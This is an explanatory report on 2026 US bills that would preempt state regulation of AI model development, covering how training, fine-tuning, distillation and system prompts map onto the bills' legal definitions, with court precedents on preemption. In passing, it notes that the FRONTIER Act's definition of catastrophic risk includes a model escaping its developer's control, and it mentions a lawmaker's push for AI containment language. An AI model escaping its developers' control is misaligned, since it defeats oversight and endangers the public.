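# Where AI model development ends and deployment begins

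## From model weights to a working product, and why US law asks where development ends

In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bills that would stop states from regulating the development of artificial intelligence (AI) models but still let states regulate deployment, meaning how companies and people use those models. To apply such a law, judges would have to decide where development ends in a production process with many steps, some of which happen after release and some of which customers carry out themselves.

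### How a model becomes a product

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model can be written as f_θ(x), where θ is the weights and x is the text it receives. To turn it into a product, people can change θ, x, or the ordinary software that supplies x and acts on the result. Here, "model" means f_θ alone. Everything else in the product, including instructions, filters, tools and account controls, is the system layer.

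The first stage is pre-training, which starts with random weights. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web, and the model predicts the next token at each position. If the model gave the correct token probability p, its error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of running time. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since it may well respond to a question with more questions.

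Post-training turns this base model into something people can use. The developer first trains it on example conversations. Then, in a method called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored by human ratings or an automatic check such as whether a program runs, and the weights are adjusted to favor whatever scored well. Much of a model's tendency to follow instructions, and to refuse some, comes from post-training. This step used to take little computation compared with pre-training. In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that the final round of training took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computation), under 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train the underlying GPT-3. That ratio is no longer a reliable guide, since the developer xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model on the same scale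 as pre-training.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Mathematically it is the same operation as post-training, and in practice the terms mostly indicate who does the training and when. For example, a hospital group that trains a finished model on its own discharge notes is fine-tuning it. Many people use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, in which they freeze a block of original weights W and learn a small correction BA, so a layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at a typical small size (rank 8) together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The user can keep the correction in a separate file or add it to W permanently. Both versions compute the same function, apart from rounding, so whether the original weights "changed" depends on how the user stores the correction.

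In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). This changes only the student's weights, and the student's developer may never have had access to the teacher's. In March 2023 a Stanford group spent under $500 collecting 52,000 worked examples from an OpenAI model, then under $100 training a small Meta model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as its teacher in the group's own informal comparison. Those figures exclude the cost of pre-training, which Meta had already paid.

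After that, the weights can stay fixed while the product keeps changing. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation, such as to answer only questions about one airline's flights and never quote a price. It changes x but not θ. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search a database or run code. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When this loop lets the model take actions toward a goal over many steps, people call the combination an agent. The same weights can be used in a homework helper and in an agent with access to a company's payment system.

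A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface, which allows it to watch for misuse, change the filters and close accounts. Or it can publish the weights for download, after which anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model or remove the filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Updates then restart the sequence. A company may swap in new weights under an old product name, or rewrite the system prompt overnight, and customers often cannot tell which it did.

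| Step | What changes | Who usually does it | Rough cost relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Weights, from random values | A small number of large developers | The yardstick |
| Post-training | Weights | Usually the same developer | A few percent or less in 2022; sometimes as much as pre-training since |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a small added set | Customers, researchers, anyone with downloaded weights | Usually well under 1% |
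| Distillation | The student's weights | The teacher's developer, or a rival | Well under 1% for a small imitation; far more for a strong general model |
| System prompt | Text the model receives | The developer and the company building the product | Close to nothing |
| Tools and scaffold | Surrounding software, and through it the text | Product companies; increasingly the developer too | Engineers' time and extra running costs, no training |
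| Release | Who can use or copy the weights | The developer | No training; serving costs grow with use |
| Updates | Any of the above | Whoever controls that part | The cost of the step repeated |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and a company can spend a great deal on any row, but the concentration of costs at the top of the table matters to the legal argument. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) make their strongest case for federal rules at model development, because a developer pays large costs up front, serves each extra customer cheaply and sells much the same model across the whole country. They argue that uses such as mortgage screening fall in areas where states have long made policy. The case for federal rules is strongest for pre-training and weakens quickly further down the table, where thousands of firms make cheap changes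 for local purposes and some of those changes still alter the weights.

Statutes usually assign duties to people or organizations rather than to steps in the process. Roughly, a developer makes a model or system, and a deployer uses it or offers it to users, though each law has its own definitions. The hospital group with its fine-tuned model could plausibly be both.

### How federal law displaces state law

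The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute can displace state law. Lawyers call this preemption. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer from the research service that advises Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide it into express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into the statute, and implied preemption, where courts infer it from the statute's structure and purpose. Implied preemption can be either field or conflict preemption. In every case, judges try to determine what Congress intended.

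For many years, courts began preemption cases with a presumption in favor of the states. Under this presumption against preemption, a court does not read a federal statute as overriding the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress made that purpose clear. The Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause. Lower courts have since disagreed on this point, as Adkins and colleagues recount. A state defending an AI law against an express clause would be unwise to count on the presumption.

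How much state law an express preemption clause displaces depends on its wording, sometimes on a single word. A clause that displaces state laws "related to" a subject reaches much further than one that displaces only state rules on a subject federal regulations are already "covering". Under a railroad statute of the narrower kind, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a train had gone too fast, because federal rules set maximum speeds, but allowed a claim about poor warning devices at the same crossing. A ban on state "requirements" normally blocks damages suits as well as statutes, but a boat safety statute's ban on any state "law or regulation" did not block such suits. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal pesticide law bars suits over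 a missing cancer warning when the federal regulator has approved the label without one.

Field preemption displaces even state laws that agree with federal law. It applies when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, or when the federal interest dominates. Nuclear safety is such a field, but its boundaries have taken decades of litigation to define. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that blocked new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about waste disposal, because California's reasons were economic. In 1990 it allowed a whistleblower at a nuclear laboratory to sue under state law, holding that a state rule falls within the field only if its effect on safety decisions is "direct and substantial". The same boundary problem would arise for AI, since a state rule about chatbots sold to children may well change how a developer trains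 its next model.

The nuclear cases also include a division between stages of production. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Court upheld a state ban on uranium mining on private land. The federal regulator has authority over milling and later stages but not over mining on private land, and most of the justices declined to ask whether Virginia's real worry was radiation. A division by stage can therefore survive in court, and it can spare judges an awkward inquiry into motive. But unlike mining and milling, which are different physical operations, post-training a model and fine-tuning it are the same operation.

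Conflict preemption can apply even when federal law does not occupy the field. One form is impossibility preemption, which applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law. The Court's usual example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. The justices call impossibility a demanding defence, but makers of generic drugs, who may not change their labels on their own, have won with it. The other form, obstacle preemption, covers state laws that a company could obey but that would frustrate Congress's aims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court blocked a suit over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among restraints. In 2011 it allowed a similar suit over a rear seatbelt because preserving the manufacturer's choice had not been an important federal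 aim in that case. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch want to abandon obstacle preemption, which was a minority view as of 2023.

Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves in force. Some savings clauses preserve whole categories of state law. Others provide only that complying with the federal standard does not excuse a company from liability in a state court. The car safety statute in *Geier* had a savings clause of the second kind, and the Court relied on it in finding that the express preemption clause did not cover the airbag suit. But the Court still held the suit preempted as an obstacle to federal law. A bill that expressly saves state laws on AI deployment might leave some of them open to the same challenge.

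Federal preemption statutes often exempt laws of general applicability, which bind everyone rather than singling out the regulated industry. Courts favor such laws even without an explicit exemption. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let customers sue natural gas pipelines under state antitrust law, even though federal law occupied the field, because the state had aimed the law at all businesses. What counts as "generally applicable" is much less settled for AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, thinks a court would probably not count California's SB 53, which puts transparency duties on developers of the most advanced models. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It is general on its face, since it forbids copying an artist's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made the copying easy. It is also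 unclear how to treat older laws that happen to burden AI most. Bullock found no case law that does much to settle these questions and expects courts to disagree on them.

Congress also cannot simply order state legislatures to stop legislating; a preemption statute has to govern private parties. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that Congress must supply a federal scheme along with the ban, which may overstate the requirement. In 1978 Congress barred states from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services" while cutting back its own controls, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court explained that statute as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules. But the airline clause was narrow. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, notes that it left in place state laws on airport zoning, airlines' liability for damaged luggage, and much else.

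### The 2025 moratorium and the turn to "development"

The first serious attempt at AI preemption covered both development and deployment, so it did not need to say where one ends and the other begins. In the original text of a 2025 budget bill, quoted in Hung (2026), House Republicans proposed barring states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House passed a version by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Senators shortened the ban to five years, tied it to broadband funding and exempted generally applicable laws, but the Senate still removed it from the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's official account, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, presents the side of Maria Cantwell,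 the committee's senior Democrat, who sponsored the amendment to remove the ban with the Republican Marsha Blackburn. Cantwell objected that states needed their laws on uses of AI, such as robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and cut some broadband funding to the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and government purchasing. The White House outlined the bill on 20 March 2026 in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking Congress to stop states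 from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. They could not punish developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with a model, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI. The administration did not define "development", which left the task to Congress. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a House discussion draft of 4 June 2026, would preempt state laws on model development. The FRONTIER Act of 23 July instead sorts state laws by regulatory function.

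## How the 2026 federal bills define development, deployment and modification

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led both GAAIA and the FRONTIER Act. They released GAAIA as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, as Obernolte's office explained in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later. It keeps much of the draft's federal safety scheme but limits the states differently.

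### Section 121 of GAAIA

Section 121 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states from passing, keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The word "any" makes this ban much wider than the draft's safety duties, which concern frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations). The ban covers even a model that a small company trains on a single machine. For a model of that size, the draft would remove state rules on development and put no comparable federal rule in their place. Trahan's office presents this as a benefit in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). California's AB 2013 makes developers of every size publish a summary of their training data, and the draft would free start-ups and open-source developers from that duty by displacing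 the law.

Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent for them. The draft's findings instead give the purpose as preempting state rules "specifically targeting" model development. A legislature can regulate an activity without targeting it. For example, a rule about what chatbots may tell children targets a product, but some companies might have to retrain a model to comply. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice and calls the preemption broad, while *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* calls it extremely narrow because the definitions concern models, not the products built on them.

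GAAIA defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function", calculated by machine learning from training data. This is f_θ alone. The definition of a developer starts by requiring that a person both set the objectives of training or fine-tuning and perform or direct the work on the weights before deployment. Development means "the acts performed or directed by a developer" on a model "prior to its deployment". The draft's examples are choosing the training objectives, training or fine-tuning the weights or otherwise substantially modifying them, and deciding before release whether the model meets safety or capability thresholds. Deploying a model means making it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software".

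The word "including" introduces the examples of development, so the list is open. Under a literal reading, a developer that writes a system prompt the day before release is developing the model, because it is performing an act on a model before deployment. Writing the same prompt the day after release would be a deployment activity. A judge would probably resist this reading, because every listed example concerns either the weights or the decision to release them, and courts commonly interpret an open list in light of its examples. But the definition depends on both timing and the kind of work, and the two can conflict.

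GAAIA also defines "deploy" twice. The general definition, in section 101, covers only frontier models, requires that a third party get access, and excludes access for developing or assessing the model. Section 121 uses a shorter definition with none of those limits. Read literally, the shorter definition might mean that a company deploys a model when it gives it to its own product team or an outside tester, and that states could then regulate everything that followed.

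Section 121 would still let states enforce laws of general applicability, and it would preserve all remedies under the common law, the judge-made rules behind most injury suits. A patient could sue a developer for training a model carelessly, even where the state could not pass a statute on careful training. States would also keep any law that applies to "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model", including laws on the distribution or use of products that incorporate a model or derive from one. They could also use the powers the draft gives them, such as helping to enforce the federal safety rules.

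Trahan's office has already applied the line between development and deployment in a way that is hard to reconcile with this text. Its list of laws that GAAIA would preempt includes part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. A product with a million users is on the market, and ordinary software can mark an image after a model has produced it, so the savings clause for activities after deployment would seem to protect this requirement. If a sponsor's office treats watermarking as development, states and companies are unlikely to agree on harder cases.

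The ban would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The draft's scheme for outside audits of catastrophic risk has the same time limit. Trahan's office argues that the deadline would force Congress to revisit the subject and consider the case law and technology that had developed by then.

### Whether new weights make a new model

Suppose a developer publishes a model with weights θ₀, and another company fine-tunes it to get θ₁. GAAIA defines a model as a set of weights that define a particular function. θ₁ is a different set of weights and defines a different function, so on a literal reading it is a new model that nobody has deployed yet. Fine-tuning would then be development, however long ago the original was released, and states could not specifically regulate it. A product whose weights change every week would return to development every week, even if the changes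 were tiny.

A judge could instead treat the fine-tuned version as the original model in altered form. Under this same-model reading, the public already has the model, so any later work on it happens after deployment, where states may regulate it. The draft also offers some support for this view. It refers to "substantially modifying the weights" of a model, which makes sense only if a model can remain the same model after its weights change. It also counts any later fine-tuning that the developer "applies to such model" toward a frontier model's computing power, again as if the model stayed the same. But retraining can be very large. If a developer released a base model and then used as much computing power again on reinforcement learning, the same-model reading would place half of the total training after deployment.

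A judge might compromise by reading "substantially" to mean that only a large change makes a new model. But GAAIA's general definition of "substantial modification" concerns a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as the release of its weights. It does not help decide how many weights a company must change, or by how much, before a small medical model becomes a new one. Low-rank adaptation makes this even harder to decide, because it can leave the original weights unchanged. A court following the definition closely would probably care more about the new function than about how the company stores its correction.

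The savings clause does not settle the matter either, since a company and a state attorney general could each make a reasonable case from its wording. It protects laws on activities after the deployment of "an" artificial intelligence model, and anyone who fine-tunes a published model is working after the deployment of some model. On that reading, the clause would leave nearly all fine-tuning by customers to the states. But its examples concern the distribution, offering and use of systems, products and services, not training.

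### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

The sponsors spent the seven weeks between the two texts taking comments, partly to narrow the effect on state law, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) no longer uses development as the test for preemption. Under section 9, no state may "adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order, or other requirement" if it "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in a "Covered Subject Area". The bill names three of these areas:

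- **Risk transparency:** a developer's disclosures about catastrophic risks, including its safety policies and test results.
- **Third-party auditing and independent verification:** outside checks on how a developer handles those risks.
- **Incident reporting:** a developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Section 9 would therefore leave in place most state rules on how companies train models. For instance, a limit on using children's photographs as training data clearly regulates development, but it is not a rule about disclosure, audits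 or incidents.

Section 9 also exempts from preemption generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state government's own purchases and use of AI. States may also "regulate the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", provided they put no substantive obligations on developers with respect to "model development, training, evaluation, or release". This last exception depends on the boundary between development and deployment, but the boundary matters less here because a state needs the exception only for a law that falls within one of the three subjects. Unlike GAAIA, the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date for its preemption and no separate clause protecting common-law remedies, but most injury suits rest on general law and would probably survive.

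The bill does not define "new", so its effect on California's SB 53, which already imposes transparency duties, is unclear. If a new obligation is one that a state adopts after the federal law, SB 53 would remain in force. If it is one that exceeds the federal duties, California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that match them. The words "adopt or enforce" suggest that the bill is meant to cover existing laws as well as future ones, and Congress could easily state this in the text.

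Section 9 mostly classifies parties by who they are rather than by when they acted. A developer is an entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, unless it is "solely a deployer". A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model probably counts as a developer, because fine-tuning is training, but a company that only writes prompts for the model probably does not. The bill does not define "deployer", and its definition of "deploy" covers only frontier models. It also drops the definition of a model as a set of weights and instead uses one from a 2020 statute on AI research.

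Deployment and modification still matter in the FRONTIER Act, mainly because they trigger federal duties. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model does not count, so a developer can send the model to a testing laboratory without deploying it. A trial in which customers use the model for real work and also report faults is harder to classify, because someone must decide which purpose was primary.

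Before deploying a frontier model that is new or substantially modified, the developer must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and any assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a risk assessment necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature, all of which a developer can do without changing the weights. A developer that retrains a model but offers it in the same way as before has arguably made no substantial modification, and must publish a report only if the retrained version is "new". The puzzle about weights therefore also arises for the proposed federal duties. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications, which might solve part of it.

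The same phrase has a different meaning a few definitions earlier. Under the bill, the computing power behind a frontier model includes the original training run and "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", so modification there is a kind of training. The developer applies it to "a preceding foundation model", which implies that the result is another model. The matching sentence in GAAIA has "such model", which implies that the result is still the same model.

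Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has the clearest rule on models derived from other models. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by fine-tuning the original, compressing its weights or merging it with another model. The order would also cover any model trained after it was issued "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, which includes distillation. Section 9 has no similar rule for when a modified model counts as a new one.

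### A hospital assistant under both bills

A hypothetical company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. It fine-tunes the model on hospital records and distils the result into a smaller model that can run on a hospital's own computers. It writes a system prompt and adds tools for searching patient files, along with a memory that saves notes from conversations and puts them into later ones. Then it sells the assistant to hospitals and updates it weekly. Neither model is large enough to be a frontier model.

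This company does not fit the usual division between developers and deployers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, says deployers cannot make the underlying safety changes because they have no access to training data or weights. That fairly describes a business that rents a closed model, but the hospital company has the weights and chooses the data for its own changes.

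| What the company does | GAAIA, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the downloaded model | Undecided: development if the new weights make a new model, otherwise after deployment | Probably makes the company a developer |
| Distils it into a smaller model | Development if the student starts from random weights; undecided if the student is itself a published model | Makes the company a developer |
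| Writes the system prompt | Probably deployment, though arguable for a prompt written before the first release | Probably does not make it a developer |
| Adds tools and memory | Probably deployment, with the same doubt | Probably does not make it a developer |
| Updates the prompt or tools each week | Deployment | No change in status |
| Updates the weights each week | Undecided, and the question recurs with each update | No change in status: it is already a developer |

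These labels matter only when a state has a law they could affect. Suppose a state specifically regulates training by forbidding anyone to train an AI model on patient records without the patients' consent. Under GAAIA, a company could ignore this law while training a student model from scratch. Whether it could also ignore the law while fine-tuning depends on the undecided question in the table. Under the FRONTIER Act, the law would remain in force because it concerns none of the three subjects. A general medical privacy law covering every use of the records should remain in force under either bill.

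Neither text would block a state rule that instead requires a clinician to check each discharge summary the assistant writes. The rule concerns how a hospital uses the product, and the hospital can follow it regardless of the model's weights.

If the state required developers of medical AI to report their products' serious errors to its health department, GAAIA would leave that law in place because the errors happen after deployment. The FRONTIER Act might preempt it. The act's incident-reporting subject includes a developer's reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase that is not limited to frontier models or catastrophic risks. A judge could well read it more narrowly, because its heading is "Frontier AI Incident Reporting" and the rest of the bill deals with frontier models. Read literally, though, the FRONTIER Act would displace a state law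 that the sponsors' earlier draft, GAAIA, would leave alone, even though they wrote the FRONTIER Act to narrow preemption. The state could avoid the problem by placing the reporting duty on hospitals, which only deploy the assistant.

If the downloaded model is a frontier model and the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against it, the order would by default apply to the company's fine-tuned version. It would bind the company itself only if the company knew of the order and acted in concert with the original developer or its affiliates or successors. The rule on derived models would not cover a student model trained before the order, but it would cover the next weekly student if the company trained it largely on outputs from the same original model.

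### The bills in December 2026

Neither text is law. The FRONTIER Act, which updates GAAIA's Commerce Department provisions, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July as H.R. 9925 and was also referred to the Science Committee. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pressed in August for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

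On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to her news release, which Targeted News Service carried. The definitions and the preemption clause in the July text may therefore change. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

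## The case for a line at the model's weights, and the case that it will not hold

The fullest public exchange about GAAIA's preemption clause was between two writers who both want Congress to regulate frontier models. In his July analysis of the draft, Bullock called its preemption of state law sweeping. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that he went wrong by writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The sponsors dropped development as their test in the July bill, but the White House had asked Congress for a line of that kind, and any bill that draws one would revive the disagreement.

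### Why defenders put the line at the weights

The essay first compares how many models and how many AI systems are built each year. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the few companies that can do it release perhaps dozens of significant new models a year. But anyone who combines an existing model with other software is building an AI system, and the author thinks people build hundreds of thousands of those a year, probably millions. If Congress preempts state regulation of model development alone, the states can still regulate most of the industry.

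The author also thinks readers confuse GAAIA's terms with those in state law, where "developer" often means anyone who builds AI software. GAAIA separates work on the model from anything built on top of it. Suppose a company rents a model and builds a tool that sorts job applications. A state law would probably call the company a developer. Under GAAIA, it did no work on the model before the model was deployed, so the state could still regulate it.

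The argument from numbers works better for frontier models than for the draft, which covers "any" model. A lender that uses machine learning to fit a credit-scoring formula to its old loan records has made a model under GAAIA. Neither writer counts companies like this, and there could be a great many.

The essay's other main argument is that companies can comply with most state AI laws at the system layer. They can change the system prompt, filter the model's output, check users' ages, add parental controls or refer users in crisis to a person. Many chatbot companies have to work this way because they do not train their own models.

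Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made an early case for keeping states out of model development in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, while California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill that its governor later vetoed. Most of the leading developers are in California, they argued, so its legislature could set the acceptable level of risk for Americans who have no vote there. They compared models to electrical outlets, which follow one national standard. States could still set different rules for uses of AI, such as hiring. But Ball and Rozenshtein conceded that the line between regulating models and regulating their use is not always clear, and that even a carefully targeted preemption law would probably block some rules on use.

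Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a similar argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They want Congress to govern the national market and states to police harmful uses inside their borders, such as fraud and discrimination. Their best example is New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025. It covered models "deployed" in New York, so a developer in another state could be liable because a stranger had built a New York service on its published weights. A small developer has few ways to prevent that. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in 2023, so a federal statute would protect developers more reliably.

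Fu and Phillips-Robins think the federal case is strongest for model development, and they called a division between development and deployment "one natural place to start". They were less sure that Congress needed to hurry, and in September 2025 they found that the feared conflict among state rules had not happened. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier safety laws, but Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical, so developers have some duplicated paperwork but, so far, little real conflict.

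### Why critics think the line will not hold

The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against GAAIA within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a more detailed case against it in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*. ARI argues that developers do all the core safety work in training, so laws against many kinds of harm in effect regulate development, regardless of which parties they name.

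ARI applies this to several harms. It argues that a company cannot patch a discriminatory model at the application layer, or fix one that suppresses wages without changing how the developer trained it. If a state requires that chatbots be incapable of encouraging self-harm, developers have to train them differently. To stop a model from copying a singer's voice, developers must train it not to or remove the singer's recordings from the training data. A state could instead forbid employers from using AI at all, but ARI calls that blunt and unlikely.

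These claims are so strong that a single counterexample weakens each of them. For example, a music service can leave the weights unchanged and refuse every request that names a particular singer. That may not work well enough, but it shows that a company can try something other than retraining.

ARI has a second argument that does not depend on where a company can fix the harm. Most AI systems that discriminate were not designed to, so a victim usually cannot prove intent, and the evidence of unequal treatment may exist only in the developer's training records. GAAIA would preserve common-law suits, in which a judge can order a company to hand over records. But someone first has to suspect the harm and pay for a lawyer, and the company must have kept the records. A state that could not regulate development might be unable to require companies to keep them.

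Bullock's objection is about what judges would do. He expects them to apply a functional test, which means asking what a law makes companies do as well as what its text names. On his account GAAIA would probably preempt a state law in either of two situations:

- The law functions primarily to regulate development.
- Companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

The second situation arises when every realistic way of complying changes the weights, θ, before deployment. If a company can comply by changing the text the model receives, x, or the software around the model, the law passes that part of the test. To apply the word "realistically", a judge would have to decide how expensive or unreliable a filter can be before it stops counting as a way to comply.

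If the draft became law, each side's evidence would help its opponents in court under this test. ARI wants child-safety laws to survive, but a company challenging one would quote ARI's claim that only retraining can satisfy such a law. The state's lawyers would quote the essay defending GAAIA, because its author insists that filters and prompts are enough.

Bullock worries most that the three-year preemption would block the stronger laws he expects states to pass in that time as the risks become harder to deny. He would accept a narrower trade, in which Congress replaced state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting with strong federal ones. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers the same three subjects.

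### The slaughterhouse and the vehicle fleets

Bullock's main authority is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided 9–0 in January 2012. In 2008 an undercover video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse dragging and shocking cattle that could not walk. California responded with a law that banned buying, selling or butchering such animals and required slaughterhouses to kill them immediately and humanely. The National Meat Association, a trade group for meatpackers and processors, sued to stop California from applying the law to pigs.

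Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, by contrast, a pig that cannot walk is classed as "suspect," as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Overturns California Slaughterhouse Regulations on Downer Pigs* explains. Workers set it apart, monitor it and slaughter it separately, and its meat may still be fit to sell. The act also bars states from adding their own requirements on the premises, facilities and operations of inspected slaughterhouses. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Meat Assn. v. Harris* (2012) reports that the Court held that the act expressly preempted California's law.

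California's rules on handling and killing the animals were the easy part of the case, since they plainly told slaughterhouses how to operate. The ban on selling the meat was harder, because a sale happens after slaughter, and California argued that states could regulate it. Justice Elena Kagan answered that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", because the only way to obey it was to keep those pigs out of production. If such bans were allowed, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it.

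By the same reasoning, if a state cannot tell developers how to train a model, it probably cannot ban the sale of chatbots whose models they trained differently. But Kagan also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, without ruling on whether they were valid. Such a ban keeps horses out of the slaughterhouse altogether and does not regulate how the slaughterhouse operates. By analogy, a state that forbids all AI therapy for children has a stronger case than one that allows it only when the developer has trained the model in an approved way.

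The Clean Air Act case concerned rules for vehicle buyers. The act bars states from adopting or enforcing any "standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area wrote six rules for operators of fleets such as buses, garbage trucks and airport shuttles. Operators adding or replacing vehicles had to choose ones that ran on alternative fuels or, under two of the rules, met strict emission limits. The agency argued that it was regulating purchases and required nothing of manufacturers, and two lower courts agreed.

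In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the agency's argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it "confuses standards with the means of enforcing standards". He reasoned that an emission standard is about the vehicle, whether the government enforces it against the maker or the buyer. He added that the right to sell an approved vehicle means little if nobody may buy it, and that if one district could adopt such rules, every district could. The Court sent the case back without striking down all six rules. In 2007 an appeals court upheld them for state and local government fleets, reasoning that a government choosing its own vehicles is acting as a customer.

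This case supports Bullock, though less directly than *National Meat*. Justice David Souter, the one dissenter, would have upheld rules that applied only when suitable vehicles were already on sale, since those did not force anyone to make new ones. Scalia thought such rules would still push manufacturers to meet the demand the rules created, but he refused to make the result depend on that. The act's words were categorical, and he saw no reason for judges to work out which purchase rules changed production. A court that took the same approach to GAAIA would start with its words, which are narrower than those of the act Scalia was interpreting.

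Defenders can also point out that GAAIA expressly saves state laws on activities after deployment. This gives them limited help, because a savings clause for later activities does not protect a rule that really sets a standard for the earlier stage. The Clean Air Act had a similar clause that let states regulate the "use, operation, or movement" of registered vehicles, but the fleet rules still ran into legal trouble because they governed the purchase of new vehicles.

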